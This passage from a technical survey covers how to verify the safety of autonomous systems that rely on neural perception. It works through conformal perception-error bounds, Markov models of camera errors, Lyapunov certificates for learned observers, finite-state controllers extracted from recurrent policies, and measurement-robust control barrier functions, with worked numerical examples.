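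This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Errors from independent tests under the same conditions meet this requirement. If the system is calibrated by day and then driven at night, exchangeability fails because the night-time error is likely to be larger than most of the calibration errors.

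### A bound for a whole run

A 20-step reachable set relies on all 20 errors staying within their bounds. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep that sum at 0.05, each step may fail with probability 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Since the rank k cannot exceed the number of calibration errors N, each step needs at least 399 calibration errors, and with exactly 399 the bound is the largest of them. For 90 steps, the minimum is 1,799 per step.

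Errors in successive camera frames are usually correlated, since the same glare or worn paint affects many frames in a row. The union bound still holds, but it can make the error bounds much looser than necessary. If all 20 errors always exceeded their bounds together, the run would fail with a probability of only 0.25%, not the 5% that the union bound allows. Treating frames from one run as separate calibration cases is a serious mistake, because ten runs of 20 frames give 200 errors but only ten samples of the lighting.

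The usual remedy is to take only the largest error from each run. The runs then need to be exchangeable, but the frames within a run can depend on one another in any way. With 199 calibration runs, the 190th smallest of these maxima bounds every error in a new run with at least 95% probability. Nineteen runs are enough for the same guarantee if the bound is the largest error in any of them.

### Why the bound should depend on the state

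The largest error in a run often comes from a few difficult places. A constant bound applies that error everywhere, including where perception is accurate, and the reachable set grows at every step as a result. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (February 2025), Waite, Geng and colleagues divide the state space into M regions and calculate a separate bound for each:

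1. For every calibration run, they record the largest error that occurred while the machine was in the region.
2. They apply the conformal formula to these maxima, with a permitted failure probability of α/M.
3. Verisig adds the region's error range to the true measurement whenever the state is in that region.

The union bound covers M regions instead of all time steps. With seven regions, a 95% guarantee requires at least 139 runs through each one, regardless of the number of time steps per run.

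The case study is the hill-climbing task Mountain Car. A convolutional network estimates the car's position from a 400 by 600 pixel greyscale image, and the controller receives the true velocity. Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs with blurred images. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, another 1,500 to calculate the bounds and the remaining 2,000 for testing. Choosing the regions from the same runs used to calculate the bounds would make the bounds too optimistic.

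The table shows the results for 90 steps at 95% confidence. The track is 1.8 units long, and the times are averages for one of 200 slices of the starting range.

| Error bound | Widest reachable set | Time per slice |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Different at each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven regions of equal width | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
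| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With seven optimised regions, the widest set was about an eighth as wide as with a constant bound, and half as wide as with bounds that vary over time. The position of the boundaries matters as much as their number, since five equal regions gave a set 0.520 wide, more than twice the width for four. The optimiser gives more weight to regions the car visits often and to early steps, whose errors have longer to grow. Extra regions increase computation time because a reachable set that overlaps several of them splits into branches.

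The later statistical-symbolic method of Geng and colleagues (December 2025), which produced the racing-car proof with 21 LiDAR rays, allows regions in two dimensions. It also lets the optimiser divide the permitted 5% of failures unevenly, so that a region with a few very large errors can take a larger share. The gain on the racing car was much smaller than on Mountain Car. The best division had eight regions and gave a proven distance of 21.1 cm from the walls, compared with 20.0 cm for the best time-dependent bounds and less than 17 cm for four regions. The study reports no result for a constant bound on this car, so the eightfold gain comes from Mountain Car alone.

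In the racing-car tests, 97.5% of runs stayed within the bounds for a typical nine-region division. That is more than the required 95%, probably because the union bound over regions is conservative.

### What the 95% refers to

The conformal guarantee averages over two random draws, the calibration data and the new run. For any particular calibration set, the true success rate is fixed and may be lower than 95%. With 199 independent calibration errors from a continuous distribution, this rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and it falls below 95% for 46% of the sets. A manufacturer that calibrates once and sells thousands of cars will care more about the rate for its own calibration set than about the average over all sets.

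A stronger guarantee uses two probabilities. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets a permitted failure rate for new cases and a permitted probability that the calibration set yields a bound that exceeds this rate. If both are 5%, a binomial calculation gives the 195th smallest of 199 errors as the bound, instead of the 190th. The true success rate is then at least 95% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The bound is looser and requires a stricter assumption, that the errors are independent as well as identically distributed.

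The guarantee also averages over starting states, so the 5% of runs that may fail could all begin in the same small part of the starting range. For the Mountain Car results, the calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but the reachable sets in the table cover only starts between −0.51 and −0.49. If all the permitted failures fell in that middle fifth, they would make up 25% of the runs that start there, so the guarantee for those starts is only 75%. A separate calibration with starts from the middle fifth would restore the 95%.

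### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

In a closed loop, perception errors influence which states the machine visits, so a fixed test set may not represent the images it will see. Waite and colleagues therefore collect whole runs with the same controller that they verify, so the errors in those runs already include the effects of earlier errors. The resulting bound applies to that controller. They leave calibration with a different controller, or in a simulator instead of the real system, to future work.

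The blurred images test a more limited kind of change than the term "distribution shift" may suggest. The network was trained on images with varying contrast and no blur, but the calibration and test runs had the same blur, and the conformal argument only requires those two to match. The experiment shows that calibration can account for a network working outside its training conditions, but not that the bound still holds if conditions change after calibration.

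Robust conformal prediction allows for such a change if its size is limited. *When Environments Shift* (2026) measures the change with a statistical distance between the old and new distributions of runs. One option is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.03, a bound that originally failed in 5% of runs can fail in at most 8%. Calibrating at 98% would restore the 95% guarantee. With 199 runs, that means taking the 196th smallest maximum.

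The 0.03 is hard to justify. When the controller changes, the equations of motion can help. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates the worst shift that an update to the controller can cause and carries the guarantee over to the updated version. No such calculation exists for a change of weather or camera, so the limit on the shift is another assumption.

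*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes adaptive conformal prediction, which avoids this assumption by re-estimating the bound during operation. However, the bound grows only after large errors have occurred, and measuring those errors requires knowing the true state. A reachable set computed before operation also can't use later corrections. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* notes that adaptive methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for the controlled system.

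### Error rates in a Markov model

A bound on perception error treats every error below it as equally possible at every step, but an analysis can instead include how often each error occurs. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The paper divides position into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and heading into three bands of about 23 degrees. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centreline or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

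The network's correct and incorrect estimates were counted on 11,108 images. Dividing each count by the number of images in its row gives the following matrix for heading.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A similar matrix covers position. These matrices, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion together form a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of reaching a failure.

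The first two steps can be worked out by hand. Suppose the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead. The controller turns right if the network reads the position correctly (probability 0.842) and the heading as left (0.304), which happens with probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. Two rarer misreadings raise the total probability of a right turn to 0.266. In the model, this turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the centreline and pointing right. A second right turn, which has a probability of 0.037 according to the matrices, would take it past the heading limit. The probability of failing in this way is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The corresponding path to the left adds 0.0005%.

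This method scales well to large networks because the model contains only the network's error rates. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a 30-step analysis. The model also calculates how often the closed loop visits each state, so the test images don't need to match those frequencies. They do need to be representative within each state. In a band 3.2 m wide, they may not be, because they may come from the middle while the controller keeps the aircraft near the edge.

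The measured rates are uncertain too. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", so this error has a probability of zero in the model. The 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but left out transitions that never occurred in the data. Within a two-hour limit, they could calculate the intervals only for a horizon of four.

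### Correlated errors and changing light

The Markov chain draws a new, independent image at every step, so the example multiplies the probabilities of two misreadings. If the same lighting caused both, the probability of failure could be as high as 3.7%, the probability of the second wrong turn alone.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using separate matrices for bright and dark images. TaxiNet's heading estimate fell in the correct band for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps. They assumed the aircraft starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability, and took the worst case for the remaining probability.

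| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Random mixture at each step | 30.7% |

The random mixture, which corresponds to the earlier model with a single matrix, overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. It is less misleading as an average. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of runs were bright and the light stayed constant within each run, the average probability of failure would be about 33%, close to the 31% from the single matrix. So the main benefit of separate matrices is that an operator can see when not to use the system. Errors can still be correlated within one kind of light, for example when a tyre mark stays in view.

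When nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, a composition rule gives an upper limit. Suppose a condition on the distribution of starting states guarantees a failure probability of at most ε in each 20-step scenario, and the surviving runs again satisfy the condition at the end. After k scenarios, the probability of failure is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6% after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, the analysis found ε = 0.306, which raises the limit to 84% after five scenarios.

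Watson and colleagues also applied the method to a simplified racing car with a simulated 21-ray LiDAR. With a nearly ideal start, the probability of failure was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. For track segments in any order, the upper bound was 74% per segment, too high to be useful. They caution against taking the absolute values literally because the model is coarse, with the car moving on a grid and turning in steps of 45 degrees. Comparisons, such as between left and right turns, are more informative.

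### Checking whether the model fits new data

Replacing each measured rate with a range accounts for limited data. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which the model checker uses the worst probabilities within the ranges. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) proves that its construction is conservative with high probability and applies it to automatic braking with the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator.

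Peper and colleagues (2025) combine such a model with a check on data from a new environment. Their guarantee for the original environment has two levels:

P_data [ P_run (safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is over new runs, and the outer one is over the data used to build the model. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, for example, the model's guarantee of 90% safe runs would hold for at least 95% of possible data sets. Stating both probabilities avoids the ambiguity of a single "95%", which could refer to either.

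The published algorithm doesn't fully guarantee the outer 95%, because it divides α by the number of possible estimates in a state but not by the number of states. One of the two case studies, a simulated agent travelling to a waypoint, has 576 states. If each state's ranges have a 5% chance of being wrong, up to 29 states could have wrong ranges on average. Dividing α by 576 as well would fix this, but it would widen the ranges and lower the proven safety probability.

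For a new environment, Peper and colleagues calculate the probability that the error rates lie within the model's ranges. They begin with a uniform prior, which treats all combinations of rates as equally plausible, and update it with the new data. Consider a simplified case in which each estimate is either correct or incorrect. If 190 of 200 original estimates were correct, the 95% range for the true share of correct estimates is 91.0 to 97.6%. If 95 of 100 new estimates are correct, the probability that the new share is in this range is about 86%. If only 80 are correct, the probability is close to zero.

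This calculation gives one score per state, and Peper and colleagues use the median as the score for the whole system. In the waypoint study, this system-wide score was 0.65 to 0.78 for four data sets from the original environment and zero for ten data sets from shifted environments. The separation is clear, but the shifts were extreme. Each moved the estimated waypoint by at least 2.45 units, although the agent had to come within 2 units of the waypoint, and the success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't conclusively label them as inside or outside the model, so the study provides no evidence that the score detects a moderate loss of accuracy.

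A median also doesn't show how low the scores are in the worse half of the states, which may include the dangerous ones. Peper and colleagues chose it because states with little new data get very low scores. They give their formal guarantee only for a stricter measure, for which they suggest the lowest score of any state. That score is still too optimistic, because the guarantee requires the rates in all states to fit at once. If the rates in ten states each have an independent 78% probability of fitting, the probability that all ten fit is only 8%.

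The safety probabilities depend heavily on the grid. Reducing the cell width from 1 to 0.5 units in the waypoint study raised the proven probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. In the comparison with shifted environments, the model guaranteed a probability of only 58%, although the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each unshifted data set. The published 99.9% guarantee for Mountain Car is for starts such as position 0.2 at the maximum speed of 0.07 per step, only about four steps from the goal at 0.45. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation and propose using smaller cells only where the model needs them.

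## Controllers with memory, state observers and beliefs

A controller that receives only single images, like the one in the braking example, needs memory to infer the car's speed. It updates this memory m with each observation y:

m′ = μ(m, y) and u = π(m, y).

The memory m can be an estimate of the machine's state x, the hidden state of a recurrent network, or one of a short list of labels. The next state depends on both x and m, so a verifier has to track them together. An observer that estimates every state variable doubles the number of variables, and a recurrent network with 64 memory units adds 64.

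### How an observer recovers a hidden speed

Suppose a machine moves along a line in steps of one second, so that p′ = p + v and v′ = v + u, and the sensor measures only the position p. An observer keeps its own estimates, p̂ and v̂. At each step it moves them by the same equations and corrects them by the gap between the measured and the estimated position:

p̂′ = p̂ + v̂ + 2(p − p̂) and v̂′ = v̂ + u + (p − p̂).

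Subtracting the true motion gives the errors a = p̂ − p and b = v̂ − v:

a′ = b − a and b′ = b − a.

After one step the two errors are equal, and after two they are zero, however large they were at the start.

A verifier can easily miss this if it keeps a separate range for each error. If both errors start between −1 and 1, the computed range for b − a is −2 to 2 after one step, −4 to 4 after two, and −1,024 to 1,024 after ten, although the true errors have been zero since the second step. The controller acts on the estimates, so the false error also widens the computed ranges of commands and states.

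A Lyapunov function avoids this build-up because the proof covers only a single step. The function V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step that starts in a region also ends there and reduces V by at least a fixed fraction, the machine converges to the target, and this guarantee has no time limit.

### A Lyapunov function over state and estimation error

Yang and colleagues trained an observer, a controller and a Lyapunov function together and produced the first formal certificates of this kind for neural controllers with output feedback. Their observer is

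x̂′ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0).

The small network φ replaces the fixed factors 2 and 1 in the example. Its second input is the difference between the actual observation and the one predicted from the estimate. Subtracting φ(x̂, 0) makes the correction zero when the two observations match, so a correct estimate stays correct.

The controller u = π(x̂, y) receives both the state estimate x̂ and the observation y. In classical linear control theory, the best controller needs only the estimate. For nonlinear dynamics, Yang and colleagues also include y, because different true states can occur with the same estimate and the observation helps to tell them apart.

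The proof treats the pair q = (x, e), where e = x̂ − x is the estimation error, as the state of one larger system. For both output-feedback systems the Lyapunov function is quadratic:

V(q) = (q − q*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(q − q*).

Here q* is the target state with zero estimation error, ε is a small positive number, and R is a matrix that training adjusts. This form is positive everywhere except at q*, so only the decrease remains to be proved:

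V(q′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(q).

With κ = 0.1, for example, V falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps.

The decrease has to hold in a region S, which consists of the points in a chosen box B where V is below a threshold ρ. Verifiers work on boxes, so Yang and colleagues restate the requirement for the whole of B. Every q in B must satisfy one of two conditions:

- V(q) ≥ ρ, which means that q is outside S.
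- V(q′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(q), and q′ is still in B.

A point in S can satisfy only the second condition, so its successor also has V below ρ and lies in S. S is therefore an invariant set and part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the loop converges.

Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box B, then certified only the largest level set of V that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with x′ = 0.9x, V = xᵀx and a square box. Every trajectory that starts in the square converges, but the older approach certifies only the inscribed disc, which covers 79% of the area. In eight dimensions, the inscribed ball fills only 1.6% of the cube. The older condition also made training fail for the quadrotor described below, because a search always found points in B where V did not decrease.

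### Training by counterexample

Training alternates between finding violations and removing them. The violation at a point q is

max(0, min{ρ − V(q), max(0, V(q′) − (1 − κ)V(q)) + c·H(q′)}),

where H measures how far q′ lies outside the box and c is a weight. The minimum makes the violation zero for points outside S. A gradient search starts from random points in B and moves them towards larger violations. Ordinary training then adjusts the observer, the controller and R to reduce the violations at all the points collected so far.

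Three more terms in the loss pull selected states into S, keep the network weights small and penalise the observer's error at the next step. Training easily diverged without the observer-error term. Yang and colleagues also start with a small box and enlarge it gradually.

A gradient search can miss violations, so the verifier α,β-CROWN carries out the proof afterwards. It takes the observer, controller, motion, sensor formula and V as a single graph. For each box, it computes lower bounds on V(q) − ρ and on the margin of the decrease condition, and splits the box if it cannot prove either condition. It splits more finely around the target, where the margin shrinks to zero. Bisection then finds the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds.

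### The pendulum and the quadrotor

The first test system is a pendulum that the controller must balance upright while measuring only its angle. In the hardest version, the motor's torque is at most a third of the torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal. The motor can therefore hold the pendulum still only within 19.5 degrees of upright. Farther out, the controller has to use the pendulum's speed, which the observer must infer.

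The other system is a drone in a vertical plane that has to hold a height of 1 m above flat ground. Its state consists of height, tilt, vertical speed and rotation speed. The sensor is a LiDAR with six rays up to 27 degrees from the drone's downward axis, each returning

(p + 1)/cos(θ − αᵢ),

clipped to between 0 and 5 m. Here p is the height relative to the target, θ is the tilt and αᵢ is the ray's fixed angle. One noise-free scan determines height and tilt, so only the two speeds are hidden. With the four estimation errors, the proof covers eight variables. The observer and controller each have two layers of eight units.

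Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the drone. The drone's box allows a height error of 10 cm, a tilt of 36 degrees and estimation errors of up to 5 cm and 18 degrees, with corresponding limits on the speeds. The certified region fills about 0.0007% of the box. An ellipsoid with the same volume as the region and the same proportions as the box would extend 38% of the way from the center to each side. With everything else exactly right, this ellipsoid would allow a height error of 3.8 cm or a tilt of 14 degrees. In simulation, the drone reached its cruising height from most states in the box, so the certified region is small more because of the limits of the proof than those of the controller.

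### Training on boxes instead of points

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the verifier's bounds, because removing violations at individual points doesn't make those bounds tight. Their training data are small boxes that together cover B. For each box, linear bound propagation computes an upper limit on the violation, and training adjusts the networks to bring that limit to zero. After every pass, the algorithm halves each box it could not verify, along the variable that gives the lowest total loss for the two halves.

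For the drone, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to 20.4 million. Training verified 94% of them, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest by checking 2.7 billion smaller pieces. A proof that started from the undivided box instead of the training boxes did not finish in 12 hours.

| System | Training data | Training time | Verification time | Volume of certified region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
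| Pendulum | Points | 7.3 min | 94 s | 6.26 | 27% |
| Pendulum | Boxes | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 12.23 | 52% |
| Drone | Points | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0007% |
| Drone | Boxes | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11% |

The drone's region is 164 times larger by volume, equivalent to 1.9 times larger in each of the eight directions. The total time for the drone fell from 9 hours to 2.8 hours, while the pendulum's rose slightly.

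The pendulum figures probably don't belong to the hardest version of the task, although Shi and colleagues list that torque limit. Yang and colleagues' box for it has a volume of only 2.5, so it cannot contain a region of 6.26. The numbers fit the larger box that they used with a torque limit four times as high. (The two papers also disagree about the drone's LiDAR, to which Shi and colleagues give four rays.)

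The number of variables remains the main obstacle. The 2.7 billion pieces correspond to dividing each of the eight variables into about 15 intervals. At the same resolution, a drone with 12 state variables and 12 estimation errors would require about 10²⁸ pieces. Both studies list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation, and neither has applied the method to images.

*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no splitting. Its observer estimates the state together with an unknown disturbance, such as the air flow near the ground. The certificate is a linear matrix inequality, which requires all eigenvalues of a matrix built from the network's weights to be negative. If it holds, a quadratic Lyapunov function proves that estimation errors of any size shrink until they are small. Training first makes the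 Lyapunov function decrease at sampled errors, then pushes the matrix's largest eigenvalue below zero.

The computation this check needs grows with the number of units in the network, but the measurement has to be a linear function of the state, which excludes both the drone's LiDAR and a camera. The observer also divides the measured discrepancy by a small number. This makes the final error small but would magnify sensor noise, which the equations leave out. The certificate covers the estimation error, not the controller. It assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance changes, and since the disturbance may depend on the state, this is partly an assumption about how well the controller works.

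Other recent work still assumes that the controller knows the exact state. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses mixed-integer programs to certify regions of attraction, but its controllers receive the full state of a machine with known equations.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network doesn't have to contain an explicit estimate. Its hidden state h is a list of numbers that it updates with every observation, for example by

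h′ = σ(Wy + Uh + b),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training determines the weights W, U and b, and with them what the numbers represent. No equation like the one for the observer's error relates h to the true state, so a verifier has to work out which hidden states can occur together with which machine states.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) reviews the attempts to do so. Unrolling the network into one copy per step takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Invariants over the hidden state cover any number of steps, but they are hard to find and often too loose. Separate intervals for the hidden numbers include combinations that no sequence of observations can produce, just as separate error ranges did in the observer example.

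Marzari and Marchesini also prove that calculating the exact share of feasible hidden states that lead to an undesired action is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula. They instead estimate the share by running the policy to collect hidden states, training a classifier to recognise feasible ones, and sampling from those it accepts. The result is the probability of an undesired action only if all feasible hidden states are equally likely. It also covers only one decision for one observation, whereas a closed-loop property covers a whole run.

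### Partially observable Markov decision processes

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can describe a machine and its surroundings if they have a finite number of states. It consists of states s, actions a, probabilities T(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a function O that assigns an observation to each state. Several states can share an observation. A policy chooses each action from the past observations and actions.

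A belief b summarises this history by giving each state a probability. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = Σₛ T(s′|s, a)·b(s) / P(o|b, a) if O(s′) = o, and zero otherwise,

where P(o|b, a) is the total probability of observing o. Suppose a car is equally likely to be slow or fast, and the controller observes only which band of distances the obstacle is in. In one step the car enters the next band with a probability of 0.2 if it is slow and 0.8 if it is fast. After one such change, the belief that the car is fast rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and after two in a row it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94.

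Finding a good policy is hard even for small models. The number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the best policy may need unlimited memory. If there is no time limit, it is undecidable whether a finite POMDP has a policy that reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold.

This result concerns the search for a policy and not the checking of a given one. A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory nodes n, a rule α(a|n, o) for choosing actions and a rule for moving to the next node n′. Combined with the POMDP, it forms a Markov chain over pairs of state and node. The probability P of reaching the goal then satisfies

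P(s, n) = Σₐ α(a|n, O(s)) Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a)·P(s′, n′),

with P = 1 at the goal and P = 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. These are ordinary linear equations, which a model checker can solve for every starting state.

### From a recurrent network to a finite-state controller

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, combine the two approaches. Reinforcement learning handles large problems well but produces a recurrent network, whose continuous memory rules out the linear equations. They therefore extract a finite-state controller from the network as follows:

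1. They insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This allows at most 3ᴮ memory nodes.
2. They simulate the modified policy and record which node follows which, for every action and observation.
3. The model checker PRISM calculates how well the resulting controller meets the specification.
4. If the controller fails, they examine the pairs of state and node that are critical to the failure. Nearly random choices there suggest that the network needs more training, and they generate new examples from those states. If the choices are clear but wrong, they allow more memory nodes.

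In one of their examples, three of the five states look the same to the controller, which has to reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.9. A controller with one node that always chooses "up" succeeds with a probability of one third, but a controller with two nodes can meet the requirement by alternating between "up" and "down".

The table shows some of the results. The objective in the maze and grid tasks is to minimise the expected cost of reaching a goal, and in the navigation tasks it is to maximise the probability of reaching a target without hitting fixed or randomly moving obstacles.

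| Task | States | Memory nodes | Extracted controller | Best conventional solver | Time for extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 14 | 3 | cost 5.34 | cost 5.23 | 114 s |
| Larger maze | 23 | 3 | cost 13.29 | cost 12.04 | 160 s |
| Small grid | 25 | 9 | cost 5.91 | cost 5.42 | 250 s |
| Large grid | 625 | 16 | cost 35.32 | no result | 6,514 s |
| Navigation | 160,000 | 9 | probability 0.98 | no result | 8,173 s |

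Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum. This is about right for the four smallest tasks, but their results are 10% worse than the best solver's on the larger maze and 9% worse on the small grid. The optimum is unknown for the largest tasks.

The guarantee applies only to the extracted controller, so an operator who wants it has to deploy that controller. The original network may act differently where rounding changed its memory. The simulations in the second step don't weaken the guarantee, because the model checker analyses the finished controller exactly.

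Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follow the same plan but treat the network as a black box, so extraction works for any architecture. They also handle a finite set of POMDPs of which only one is the true model. After each extraction, a verifier finds the model in which the controller does worst and adds it to the training set. Their method outperformed existing solvers on problems with large state spaces. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) considers transition probabilities known only within ranges. The method calculates a lower bound on performance that holds if the true probabilities are within those ranges.

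### Neural perception inside the model

In these models, a fixed table gives the observation for each state. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford replaces the table with a neural network and allows a continuous environment. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023), a ReLU classifier maps the environment's state to one of a finite number of percepts, such as "the car is in grid cell 7". Because the boundaries between percepts are piecewise linear, working backwards through the network's layers divides the state space exactly into polyhedra, each with a single percept.

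The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, where a reward k steps ahead counts βᵏ times its value. It maintains lower and upper bounds on the best achievable reward and explores beliefs where the bounds are far apart, splitting polyhedra as needed, until the gap at the initial belief is below a chosen limit. This works because the discount factor β makes distant rewards contribute little.

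In one case study, a car that is uncertain of its position must park among obstacles. With an 8 by 8 environment and a perception network of 15 hidden units, the computation took 22 to 35 minutes and produced up to 1.4 million polyhedra. In the other, an aircraft avoids an intruder by climbing or descending, with advisories from nine networks of 16 hidden units each, and the computation took 2 to 40 minutes. The networks in both cases receive positions, speeds and times instead of camera images. The aircraft's vertical motion is linear, and Yan and colleagues note that the nonlinear horizontal version would distort the polyhedra into shapes the method cannot represent.

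A strategy with a high expected reward can still be unsafe. In a smaller parking task, the penalty for a collision was 1,000 points and the reward for each step in the parking space was 1,000. The computed strategy drove upwards from all three possible starting points, although this could lead to a collision. Raising the penalty to 5,000 made all the paths avoid the obstacle. But with β = 0.8, discounting reduces even that penalty to 58 points if the collision is 20 steps away. A separate check therefore has to confirm that the strategy avoids the unsafe states.

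The group has extended the model to games in which an opponent knows the full state. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) reports that the operations on polyhedra require a lot of computation, and *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) shows how to compute strategies during play.

### Convergence or a probability of success

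The drone's Lyapunov certificate applies to every start in the certified region and to all later time. The region is invariant and lies within 10 cm of the target height, so a drone that starts there never hits the ground 1 m below. The certificate gives no guarantee for starts outside the region.

Model checking computes a probability of success for each starting state, so it is still useful when failure is possible. In the largest navigation task, about 2% of runs fail, and some of these failures may be unavoidable because the obstacles move randomly. Requiring certain success could rule out every controller for such a task. The 2% figure depends on the obstacles moving with the assumed probabilities and on a grid adequately describing the robot's motion.

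A POMDP can include sensor noise as further transitions with known probabilities, but Yang and colleagues' certificate allows uncertainty only in the initial state and estimate and assumes that every later LiDAR reading is exact. With persistent noise, convergence to a single point is generally impossible, as in the earlier one-variable loop with measurement error. A certificate for a noisy sensor would have to prove convergence to a small set around the target, with V decreasing everywhere outside that set under the worst permitted noise.

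## Designing controllers that stay safe under sensing error

A designer can build safety into a controller by limiting the commands it may issue, instead of checking a finished controller. The usual tool is a control barrier function. The original version assumes that the exact state is available, while later versions add a margin for sensing error or work directly on sensor readings.

### Control barrier functions

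A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. The controller limits how fast this number may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh, with γ > 0.

The condition allows h to fall quickly far from danger, but not to fall at all at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least e^(−γt) times its starting value, so a machine that starts safe stays safe. A function qualifies as a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition.

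A safety filter applies this condition to the commands of another controller. At each step, it replaces any command that breaks the condition with the closest command that satisfies it. The other controller can therefore be an unverified neural network of any size.

Suppose a robot approaches a wall at speed u and must stay at least 2 m away. With d as the distance to the wall, h = d − 2 and dh/dt = −u. If γ is 1 per second, the condition becomes

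u ≤ d − 2.

At 6 m, the robot may drive at up to 4 m/s. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 5 m/s to 4 m/s and leaves 3 m/s unchanged. The example assumes the robot can change speed instantly. For a car with braking deceleration a, h would also have to subtract the stopping distance, v²/(2a).

A barrier function may certify only some of the states from which the machine could stay safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a larger certified set allows more starting states and can make the safety filter less cautious, although how often the filter intervenes also depends on its design and the form of the barrier function.

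### A margin for sensing error

If the sensor reads 0.5 m too high, the filter in the example permits a speed of d − 1.5, and the robot stops only 1.5 m from the wall. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) derives a margin that prevents this.

They consider machines for which dh/dt has the form a(x) + b(x)·u, where a(x) is the change that happens without any command. The barrier condition is then c(x, u) ≥ 0, with

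c(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)·u + γh(x).

The condition has to hold at the true state x, but the controller knows only an estimate x̂ that is wrong by at most ε. Suppose a, b and γh change by at most L_a, L_b and L_h per unit of change in the state. These limits are called Lipschitz constants. Moving from x̂ to x can then lower c by at most ε times their combined effect:

c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(L_a + L_h + L_b|u|).

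The true state therefore meets the condition if the controller chooses u so that

c(x̂, u) ≥ ε(L_a + L_h + L_b|u|).

In the wall example, a = 0 and b = −1 everywhere, so L_a and L_b are zero. The term γh = d − 2 changes by 1 per metre, so L_h = 1. With distance known to ±0.5 m, the permitted speed is

u ≤ d̂ − 2 − 0.5.

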